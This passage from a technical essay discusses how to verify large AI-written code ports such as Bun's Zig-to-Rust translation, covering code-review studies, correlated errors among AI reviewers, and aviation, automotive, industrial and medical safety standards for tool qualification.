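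Such comments are of little use for a literal port, which deliberately keeps the original's structure. Reviewers of a port should instead be told to read it side by side with the original and look only for differences in behaviour.

### Experiments on reviewing AI-written code

Knowing that a model wrote the code seems to make people more careful, at least for a short time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which participants who were told that the code came from an AI model searched and checked more than those who were not, but also had a higher mental workload. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which professional programmers reviewed Python files. Some participants saw certain passages with a label naming a fictional AI tool, while others saw the same passages without it. The label led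 people to spend more time on the code but not to examine it more closely.

Both experiments used short pieces of code, so neither shows what happens when people read code for weeks. Reviewers' workload is already growing. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each pull request.

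Over-trust is easier to see when people get help from an AI reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers started from a review written by a language model. The model's comments drew the developers' attention to certain places. These developers found more minor problems than those working alone, but no more serious ones, and saved no time. This suggests that people reviewing a port should read the code before they see the AI reviewer's comments.

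*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses one company's records to examine whether lenient review let more faulty AI-written code through, and the results are somewhat reassuring. In the week after an AI-written pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so people who used AI were mostly just busier. The records don't link each fix to the change that caused the bug, and a bug that took more than two weeks to appear would not have counted.

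### The dispute over reading agents' code

In July 2026, two well-known programmers took opposite positions on whether anyone should read code that agents write. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, posted "I read the code" on 3 July. On 23 July, Robert C. Martin, who wrote the popular programming book *Clean Code*, posted that he reads none of the code agents write, arguing that this is the only way to benefit from their speed.

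Instead of reading his agents' code, Martin requires it to pass checks that include unit tests, tests written as structured English sentences, complexity limits and mutation testing. There is a good case for this, because tests can run again after every change, whereas a reading is out of date as soon as an agent edits the file. Mutation testing also measures the tests' catch rate, which few teams know for their human reviewers. Martin still checks the most important acceptance steps himself, according to *开发者是否应阅读AI生成代码？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The same article says that AI writes the tests and checking tools as well as the code, so a misunderstanding could end up in both.

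By September Martin had changed his mind about the constraints. In a post quoted in Fowler's *Fragments* (2026), he says the agents had improved so much that he no longer needed his "harness", meaning the whole system of constraints and not just a test harness. He doesn't mention going back to reading the code. Fowler, a well-known author on software design, found Martin's posts "frustratingly light on detail", and they include no defect rates that others could use to judge the result. Even if Martin is right about the agents, a safety-critical port would still need its tests, because they help the agent write better code and are also the evidence that convinces people who didn't take part.

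Seemann (2026) replied to Martin in October in *Releasing AI-generated software*. Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but conceded that reading never guaranteed this either. He sees no fundamental reason to reject a process without human readers if it produces fewer defects than one with them, though he doesn't claim that this has happened yet. His objection is about responsibility, because some errors will still get through, and a court can punish the person who approved the release but not the model.

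This position is softer than the one Seemann took in March. In *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), he ruled out unsupervised agents for anything important, and pointed to James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's emissions fraud. In October he compared unread code to Tesla's self-driving system, which the Danish authorities approved in June on the condition that the human driver remains responsible. The comparison reveals a weakness in relying on responsibility alone, because making someone answer for a million lines of code gives them no way of knowing whether the code is right.

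Others argue that responsibility requires understanding. Huxiu quotes distributed systems engineer Cindy Sridharan as saying that people who can't debug their code can't claim to own it, and that customers who care about reliability shouldn't trust them. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, also holds that ownership depends on understanding, which people can't hand over to AI, but he accepts unread code for prototypes and personal software.

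The argument is strongest in safety engineering, because someone has to explain a failure before the machine can go back into use. In March 1986, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave a patient in Texas a massive overdose. The manufacturer's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, and the hospital started using the machine again (Leveson and Turner 1993). Less than a month after the first accident, it gave another patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then worked out that the fault appeared when the operator edited the treatment settings quickly. An older model had the same software fault, but separate safety hardware had prevented it from hurting anyone.

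That case shows the need for someone who can trace a failure, and having read every line is not quite the same thing. The Therac-25's makers had their own code and still didn't find the cause in time. The type of port also affects how much a team's existing knowledge helps. Sumner says that anyone who understands Bun's Zig code also understands the literal Rust translation, so the team's knowledge carried over. Krieger's port had a new design, so knowing the old program would help much less.

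Osmani (2026) used to advise people to review every line of generated code. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, he now says that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that other methods can replace a full reading. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) warns that engineers of safety-critical systems may rely on AI tools too much or reject them without good reason.

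### Reading part of a port

Sumner read much of the Bun port, but not all of it, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side. He also checked whether the AI reviewers were finding real discrepancies and enforcing the translation guide. This is useful because a mistake in the guide can affect hundreds of files. Anthropic recommends the same approach and advises others to spend most of their own time on the guide and the first trial translations, before the agents produce most of the code.

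Reviewing a random sample of functions works well for detecting a bad port, but it can't easily show that a port is safe. Suppose a reviewer compares 300 randomly chosen functions with their originals and finds no errors. By the 3/n bound, at most about 1% of all the functions are wrong, with 95% confidence. In a program with 20,000 functions, that still allows 200 faulty ones, or 400 if the reviewer notices only half of the errors.

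Reviewers can do better by choosing where to look. At the time of Sumner's account, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust code were inside "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety. One person could read those lines in about 68 hours. Reading only those lines would have missed the call that disappeared from release builds, because `debug_assert!` is ordinary safe Rust. A team therefore also needs a list of known differences between the two languages to search for.

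### How AI models reviewed the Bun port

Bun's agents reviewed each other's work in a process Sumner calls adversarial review. One copy of Claude wrote the code, two or more other copies looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. Each reviewer worked in a separate context, without the writer's earlier text. It normally saw only the changes, with an instruction to assume they contained a mistake.

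Sumner justifies the separation by saying that authors, human or AI, tend to defend their own work. Research on AI reviewers supports hiding the author's explanations. In one case examined by Yang, He and colleagues, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both described its intended behavior. Comments are part of the change, so they can still mislead a reviewer that sees only the change. Removing them before one of the reviews would help.

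One of the errors that the reviewers caught was in the code that closes a pipe, a channel through which Bun exchanges data with another program. In simplified form:

```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(on_pipe_close);
} // Rust frees the pipe's memory here
```

Bun leaves the closing to libuv, a C library for input and output, which doesn't finish the job immediately. The program therefore runs in this order:

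1. Bun asks libuv to close the pipe. The call returns at once, but libuv keeps the address of the pipe's memory for later.
2. The block ends. The variable `pipe` owns the memory, so Rust automatically frees it.
3. Shortly afterwards, libuv uses the address it kept, although another part of Bun may by then have stored something else there.
4. When libuv has finished, it calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the same memory again.

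Step 3 is a use-after-free and step 4 is a double free. Either can crash the program or corrupt its data. Zig has no automatic cleanup, so the same sequence would be correct there, but translating it line by line into Rust creates these bugs. The Rust compiler accepted the code because it can't check what a C library does with an address. A test could easily pass too, since freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while.

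The correction tells Rust not to free the memory, so that only `on_pipe_close` does:

```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(pipe) => {
    Box::leak(pipe).close(on_pipe_close);
}
```

The reviewer could find this error from the changed lines alone, given some knowledge of libuv. Reviewers can't detect some other translation errors without the original. A reviewer can't tell from the number 64 that the Zig program allowed 2,048 filenames in a block, or know that the old program ignored a stray byte without seeing the old code. In the trial on three files, Sumner's reviewers did compare the Rust with the Zig. For a port, a better rule would be to give reviewers the original and the translation, but not the translator's explanations.

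Sumner calls the pipe error one of many that the reviewers caught, but he doesn't say how many they missed. He says two reviewers checked every line, so the 19 known regressions probably all got past at least two reviewers and the tests.

### How many errors AI reviewers miss

Yang, He and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 real changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Half of the bugs were found during human review and the rest only after the change was merged. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

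Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 64.2% of those they had missed. Yang, He and colleagues therefore calculate that people and the model together would have caught 82.1%:

```text
0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%
```

The human share of 50% results from how the bugs were chosen, so it isn't a measured detection rate. But the 64.2% shows that an AI reviewer can find many of the errors people overlook.

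The models did worse on large changes and on bugs that aren't visible in the changed lines. On 800 changes from two large private programs, detection was up to 25.5% lower, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the rest of the program to find. The leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They also ran code in only about 8% of their steps. A model reviewing a port could run code much more often, because it can test the original and the port on any input it finds suspicious.

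Shen and colleagues tested a harder case, using agent-written changes to the web framework Django that had already passed the project's tests. Stricter tests and a comparison with the official fixes showed that 55 of the 90 changes were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, at a high effort setting that makes it work longer, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes (45%). Two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, accepted 27 and 28. Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct changes.

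The 45% probably overstates the danger. In 32 of the 55 cases, the written request may not have included the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The change clearly broke a stated requirement in only six cases, and Opus accepted one of them. Across all the models and settings, 290 reviews accepted a wrong change, and in 111 of them the reviewer described the defect but treated it as acceptable.

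A port makes that judgement easier because the original program defines the required behaviour. A team can tell its AI reviewers to report every difference in behaviour without deciding whether it is harmless. A script can then run both programs on the input the reviewer names. This is realistic because 216 of the 232 rejections in the study included a concrete example or a command that showed the problem.

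Shen and colleagues also found that Opus accepted 71% of the wrong changes when its review drew on a memory of the official correction from its training, compared with 46% in other reviews. The remembered cases may have been harder. But a model that reviews a port of a famous open-source program may also recall the original from training, and could judge the port against an imperfect memory instead of the actual code.

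### Why two reviewers miss the same errors

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9%. Engineers once made the same assumption of independence about bugs in programs. They proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a vote on the result, so that a bug in one version wouldn't change the result.

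John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a system that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

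Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 130 inputs. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the students had independently made the same plausible mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but computers round numbers. The cosine of 0 is 1 and the cosine of 0.001 radians is 0.9999995, so a comparison to six digits treats the two angles as equal.

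Programs can also fail together without any common misunderstanding, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown this mathematically in 1985. The same applies to reviewers. Suppose that half of the errors in a port are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 50%. Each reviewer misses 30% overall, but together they miss more than 9%:

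```text
(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 13%
```

Language models have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did, because they learn from much of the same text. Developers in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) worried that errors would go unnoticed if AI both wrote and reviewed the code. Measurements on other tasks support them:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.
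- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by three models from different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models.

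On the last of these findings, using a better model may reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike. None of the three works tested code review, however. The counts that Shen and colleagues published make it possible to calculate the overlap for two reviewers of the same 55 wrong changes. Opus at medium effort missed 26 and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 13:

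```text
26 × 28 / 55 ≈ 13
```

Opus missed 26 changes, and Haiku missed 21 of the same ones. Adding Haiku's review therefore reduced the number of missed changes from 26 to 21, whereas it would have halved the number if the two models' misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.57. Two reviewers of a port might overlap less, because both of these models come from Anthropic and some of the shared misses may have been reasonable decisions to accept a change.

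For two reviewers who each miss a share m of the errors, with a correlation r between their misses, the share that both miss is:

```text
m² + r × m × (1 − m)
```

If a port contains 100 errors and each reviewer misses 30, the result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation | Errors that both reviewers miss |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 15 |
| 0.57 | 21 |
| 1 | 30 |

There is only weak evidence that using reviewers from different companies helps. Yang, He and colleagues had another model combine three reviews of each change into one list. With three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of bugs that appeared in the top five comments rose from 65.6% to 68.0% for bugs that people had caught in review, and from 49.0% to 53.6% for other bugs. With reviews from three different models, it rose slightly less, to 66.8% and 52.8%. Both methods cost more than three times as much as a single review. The limit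 of five comments may have hidden some of the benefit, since the combined list could leave out a bug that only one reviewer had found. A team checking a port should test every objection, even if only one reviewer raises it, rather than apply such a limit or take a vote.

Correlation can also mislead a team about how many errors remain. Inspectors sometimes estimate this from the overlap between two reviewers, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many marked ones they catch again. The estimated total is the number that one reviewer found, multiplied by the number that the other found, divided by the number that both found. Take the port with 100 errors, two reviewers who find 70 each and a correlation of 0.57. Both find the same 61 errors, and together they find 79:

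```text
70 × 70 / 61 ≈ 80
```

The team would conclude that about one error was left when there were 21. Two AI reviewers that keep reporting the same problems may look thorough because they are good at finding the same kinds of errors, which also means they miss the same ones.

Mutation testing gives a more reliable answer, because the team knows how many bugs it planted and can count how many each reviewer misses and how many all of them miss. The planted bugs should include kinds that have caused trouble in real ports, such as a call that disappears from release builds or a placeholder that nobody replaced. Giving human reviewers the same test would show whether they catch the bugs that the models miss.

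## What safety standards and regulators require

Under most safety standards, a team that generates code with a tool, such as an AI model that translates programs, must either qualify the tool or check its output as if the tool were untrusted. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it is reliable enough for its output to go unchecked.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, the bodies that publish the main aviation standards. According to the Forum's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool that could put an error into aircraft software needs no qualification if the team verifies its output independently of the tool. Aerospace projects typically leave their compilers unqualified because tests of the finished program also check the compiler's output.

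Tests alone would not usually be enough for an AI translator, because it produces source code, and the aviation standard has separate requirements for source code at all but the lowest levels. A compiler, by contrast, produces machine code, which the team has to test anyway.

### Assurance levels for aircraft software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011. It isn't law, but the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations (circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). A manufacturer that chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

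A separate safety assessment sets the level according to the worst effect a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---:|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statements, decisions and conditions (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

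*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) works out the safety argument behind these objectives, which DO-178C never sets out in full. The standard ensures that software meets its requirements and relies on a separate process to make those requirements safe. A team can therefore follow DO-178C perfectly and produce software that correctly implements a dangerous requirement. The Ariane 5 guidance unit had such a requirement in its specification, which required the unit to shut down after an error.

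### Tracing code to requirements

At Levels A to C, developers turn each system requirement into more and more detailed ones, and record the links between them, the code and the tests. For the valve-limiting function used earlier, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The software never commands the valve past fully open. |
| High-level requirement | The commanded opening is at most 100%. |
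| Low-level requirement | `limit(x)` returns 100 if x is above 100, and x otherwise. |
| Source code | `if x > 100 { 100 } else { x }` |
| Test | The input 101 gives 100. |

The links between requirements and code work in both directions, so the team can find requirements the program doesn't yet implement and code that no requirement calls for. The team has to remove or justify that extra code. The Python port of Codex CLI, for example, recovers from some server errors that the original didn't handle. In aircraft software, that improvement would need its own requirement and tests.

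A port can keep the original's system and high-level requirements. Some low-level requirements may describe C data structures that no longer exist, and the team has to relink the requirements to the source code for every function. A literal port makes relinking much easier, because a script can match functions by name and people only have to handle the exceptions.

If the original code never had written requirements, someone has to produce them. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) suggests using AI to work out what existing code is for and write the requirements. Like the recovered specifications discussed earlier, these requirements could contain the model's misreadings and the original code's bugs.

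### Whether a person has to read every line

DO-178C requires evidence about all of the source code at Levels A to C. Human review is the usual way to get that evidence, but the standard does not require a person to read every line.

The evidence has to show that the code:

- meets its low-level requirements and can be traced to them;
- fits the software's architecture;
- follows the project's coding standard;
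- is accurate and consistent, which includes matters such as overflow and uninitialised variables.

Levels A and B also require that the team be able to verify the code, so it can't contain parts that no test could reach. Reading only a random sample of functions would leave the rest without this evidence.

At Level D, however, producing low-level requirements and source code is no longer among the objectives, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). A team could therefore comply without reading a Level D port, as long as the program passed its tests against the high-level requirements and met the other objectives.

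For the higher levels, AdaCore's *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews* (2024) counts 31 objectives that call for a review or an analysis. A review is a qualitative judgement, typically by a person with a checklist, while an analysis gives repeatable evidence. On a conventional project with requirements in ordinary language, people meet 29 of the 31 by review. Tools handle the other two, which cover conformance to the coding standard and the code's accuracy and consistency. This split is customary rather than required, because DO-178C doesn't prescribe a method of review. Where it asks for an independent reviewer, it says that "a tool may be used to achieve equivalence to the human verification activity".

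It's hard to show that a tool is equivalent to human review, because DO-178C doesn't specify how many errors a human review should find. Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason for some of the standard's objectives. The committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why. A team could plant bugs and compare how many the tool and the human reviewers find, but the regulator would still have to accept the result.

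### Independence

For some objectives, the person who checks the work can't be the person who did it. According to AdaCore, this applies to 16 of the 31 review objectives at Level A, seven at Level B and none at Levels C and D.

*Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, summarises the official explanation of this rule. The rule is meant to stop one misreading from affecting both the software and its verification. The checker can work for the same company and manager as the programmer, but whoever writes the code shouldn't also write the tests for its low-level requirements.

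Two copies of a model are likely to misread the same line in the same way, even when they work separately. Having one copy write a port and another review it therefore risks the shared errors that the rule is meant to prevent. A person or a proof checker is a safer reviewer for these objectives.

### A worked example of MC/DC

Under DO-178C, the team writes tests from the requirements, then measures which parts of the code the tests run. Code that never runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. A port can reuse the original's requirements-based tests, but the team has to measure coverage again because the new code has different branches. Comparing the port with the original on random inputs adds useful evidence but doesn't replace these tests, because their expected results come from the requirements.

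The strictest measure, which applies at Level A, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose an aircraft should engage reverse thrust only if the pilot has pulled a lever and the wheels on at least one side are on the ground:

```rust
if lever && (left || right) { engage_reverse_thrust(); }
```

This has the form "A and (B or C)". A single test in which the whole condition is true runs every statement. Adding one in which it is false covers both outcomes of the decision. MC/DC also requires tests showing that each of the three inputs can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

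| Test | A: lever pulled | B: left wheels down | C: right wheels down | Reverse thrust |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 2 and 3 only in C. The result changes in each pair, so each input affects it. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2^n. With ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

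Even full MC/DC can miss a dangerous translation error. Suppose the port loses the parentheses:

```rust
if lever && left || right { engage_reverse_thrust(); }
```

Rust evaluates `&&` before `||`, so this means "(A and B) or C". The faulty version passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it too. But when only the right wheels are down, it engages reverse thrust even if the pilot hasn't touched the lever. Changing test 4 to "No, No, Yes" would expose the error and still give full MC/DC on the correct version. Comparing the port with the original on all eight combinations would also expose it, and would take very little time. For small decisions like this, a team should do both.

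At Level A, the team must also account for machine code the compiler adds that doesn't correspond to anything in the source. Array bounds checks are a standard example. Rust's compiler adds many of them, so a Level A port from C to Rust needs evidence about what the program does when one fails.

### Qualifying the translator or the checker

A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification. The required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the software's level and on the harm the tool could do, with TQL-1 the strictest:

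| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also uses its result to skip other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An AI translator whose output nobody verified would fall in the top row. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives the similar example of a generator that turns diagrams into Level A source code, which nobody then checks against the diagrams. TQL-1 has 76 objectives, which cover the tool's own requirements, design, code and tests much as DO-178C covers aircraft software.

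It's difficult to see how a language model could meet them. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can trace them to requirements. In a discussion of neural networks on board aircraft, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes such numbers as often "inscrutable to human review". Qualification also applies to a tool's use on a specific aircraft system, so a team that switched to a newer model would need new evidence.

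The checker is much easier to qualify. TQL-5 has only 14 objectives, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software describes it as a "full black box approach" that requires no evidence about how the tool was developed. But a tool that compares a port with its original probably belongs in the middle row if the team uses its result to skip the source-code review. At Levels A and B, it would then need TQL-4, which requires some evidence about its development.

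A small, conventional program such as a proof checker could plausibly reach that level. One of DO-330's FAQs covers using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. R2C2 works similarly, though the team would also need evidence for the definitions its proofs assume.

An AI reviewer would be harder to qualify, even at TQL-5. Its users would have to define which errors it detects and then show that it detects them. Even the best models miss many bugs, so users could claim only limited detection. Human reviewers also miss many bugs, but the tool qualification requirements don't apply to them.

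### Credit for proofs

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows proofs to replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, which means it never reports that a property holds when it might not, and the team has to justify every assumption. VERT's proofs would not count, because they did not cover runs that went past the loop limit. Proofs have already replaced some of the unit tests for Airbus A380 software, as Jean Souyris and colleagues at Airbus described in 2009.

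AdaCore recommends writing low-level requirements in a formal notation, such as SPARK contracts, so that tools can do much of the review. The reasoning is sound, but someone still has to write and check the contracts. Some tests must always run on the aircraft's real computer, because a proof about source code doesn't cover the hardware.

DO-178C asks for evidence that the code meets its requirements, whereas a refinement proof compares the port with the original. A team with an approved original could connect the two:

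```text
The original meets its low-level requirements.
The port does only what the original is allowed to do.
Therefore the port meets the same requirements.
```

This works only for behaviour that the proof covers and inputs for which the original has a defined result. It's no stronger than the evidence for the first line, which may consist of old reviews and tests. None of the standard's objectives requires a comparison of two programs, so the team would have to get the regulator to accept the argument before relying on it. The team would still need separate evidence that the new code follows its coding standard and has complete links to the requirements.

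Exhaustive testing is a simpler alternative for very small functions. DO-178C allows it to replace another verification activity when the component is simple and isolated. The byte-packing function from the earlier example has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. At ten million a second, one processor core could try them all in just over seven minutes. The expected results would have to come from the requirements, not just from the original code.

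### Replacing software that is already approved

Approved software can keep its original approval in a new aircraft if nobody changes it, its level is high enough and its service history is acceptable. If someone changes it, the FAA circular requires a change impact analysis, in which the manufacturer works out what the change affects and which verification to repeat.

A port changes every line, so an analysis of the change's effects would probably lead to new verification of all the source code and machine code. Much of the work on system and high-level requirements could be reused. DO-178C also applies to much smaller changes. According to the FAA's guide to the standard, the manufacturer has to analyse the effect of new code generator settings because they can alter the code it produces. Moving to a different processor means repeating some of the tests that run the software on its hardware.

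Regulators approved many older aircraft programs under DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C. A manufacturer may keep using DO-178B for changes if it has maintained the original plans, processes and tools and can still use them. A port from C to Rust needs a new compiler and a new coding standard, so the manufacturer would probably have to move to DO-178C and DO-330.

The circular also limits how closely a port can copy the original. Before reusing or changing old software, the manufacturer has to review its service record and plan how to fix any fault that could affect safety in the new installation. The manufacturer can't keep such a fault just because the original had it. The original's years of service can support its continued use, but they are weak evidence for a port, as the discussion of failure rates explains.

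### Cars, industrial systems and medical devices

Other industries apply the same principle with different categories.

| Standard | Used for | Grades of software | An AI translator whose output nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-330 | Aircraft | Levels E to A | TQL-1 at Level A |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | ASIL A to D | Tool confidence level 3 |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial systems | SIL 1 to 4 | Class T3 |
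| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Classes A to C | No tool classes |

For cars, ISO 26262 rates a tool by whether a fault in it could introduce or hide an error, and by how likely the team is to prevent or detect that. If the team is highly confident that it would, the tool gets confidence level 1 and needs no qualification. If confidence is low, the tool gets level 3, and for the most critical software the standard highly recommends either validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard.

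A manufacturer could therefore use an unqualified AI translator if its own checks on the port were good enough. After Hassnain's re-test, it could hardly assume that its checks were good enough, so it would need evidence, such as tests showing that they catch most deliberately planted bugs. ISO 26262 also highly recommends inspecting the code of more critical software, but a manufacturer can use another method if it explains why that method is adequate.

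Safety evidence for car software doesn't automatically count for aircraft. A joint task force of the US and European aviation regulators has written 20 criteria for judging whether another standard could be used in place of DO-178C, the aviation software standard. The task force picked ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard, for the first trial, according to EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024). The criteria are for comparing whole standards, so a manufacturer can't use them to get a single product approved.

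IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial systems, classifies a tool by what it produces. A text editor is T1, a test tool is T2, and any tool whose output contributes to the running program is T3. An AI translator is T3 no matter how carefully the team checks its output. But if the team has no evidence that the translator conforms to its specification, the standard allows them to control the effects of its faults in other ways, which could include thorough checks of the port.

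For medical devices, IEC 62304 requires developers to verify each unit of software whose failure could cause injury. It lets them choose the method and sets no minimum test coverage. The US FDA expects manufacturers to validate their development tools for the intended use. Under its 2002 guidance on software validation, they can use other evidence if they cannot test a compiler exhaustively. Its 2017 guidance on changes to existing devices also applies to ports. A manufacturer that changes the programming language, such as from C to C++, must assess the effects before deciding whether the device needs a new FDA submission.

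### The position on AI tools in 2026

Most new rules on AI in aviation and cars concern AI inside the product, such as a neural network that recognises a runway. The network's behaviour depends on training data, and engineers can't derive it step by step from requirements. An AI-written port is ordinary code. It stays the same after release, people can read it, and the usual tests and proofs apply. The rules for AI inside a product therefore don't cover it unless it contains a trained model.

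The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote a discussion paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. Most of the paper (EASA, 2026) is about AI in aviation systems, but one paragraph covers AI tools that approved organisations use. If an organisation fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If it relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

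EASA applied the old rule to AI-written code, without exempting it or adding a requirement that people read it. The paper doesn't define "fully", however, which is the word that matters most for a port. A million matching outputs would hardly count as full verification of a flight controller, though a proof might for the behaviour it covers.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap similarly holds companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". The FAA gives high priority to research on using language models to develop software, test it and trace requirements. It thinks they might do this work more reliably than people, but warns that the models can invent material or fail to meet some of the criteria.

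Charrier, who works for the embedded software company Wind River, took a stricter position at a June 2026 workshop of ELISA, a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems. He concluded that "we need a human in the loop" for an AI tool to earn certification credit until the qualification standard changes. He argued that qualification depends on predictable tools, whereas AI results are probabilistic, and that users may not know how the AI was trained, how often it is wrong or why it reached a decision.

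These are good reasons not to qualify the AI model itself. They matter less when the team verifies a finished port, because the port is a fixed file and its verification doesn't depend on whether the model would write the same file again. The objections apply fully if an AI model also does the checking, since the team then relies on its output. Charrier's conclusion is also compatible with a process in which people approve the requirements, the assumptions and the results of a qualified checker, but don't read every line of code.

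Standards bodies are working to fill the gap. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* reports that ISO 22440, a standard on functional safety and AI systems, was still a draft as of June 2026. An appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools could eventually give teams a recognised way to do this. EUROCAE and SAE, a US standards body, planned to publish ED-324/ARP6983 at the end of 2026. That standard is mainly about machine learning inside aviation products, so it may not change much for AI-written ports.

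The developers of Bun, Ladybird and the other large AI-made ports described earlier don't report a safety certification for any of them, and none of these programs controls a dangerous machine. A certified AI-made port could still exist, because manufacturers show their software evidence to regulators but rarely publish it. Without a public example to follow, the first teams to seek approval will have to work out with their regulator what counts as full verification.
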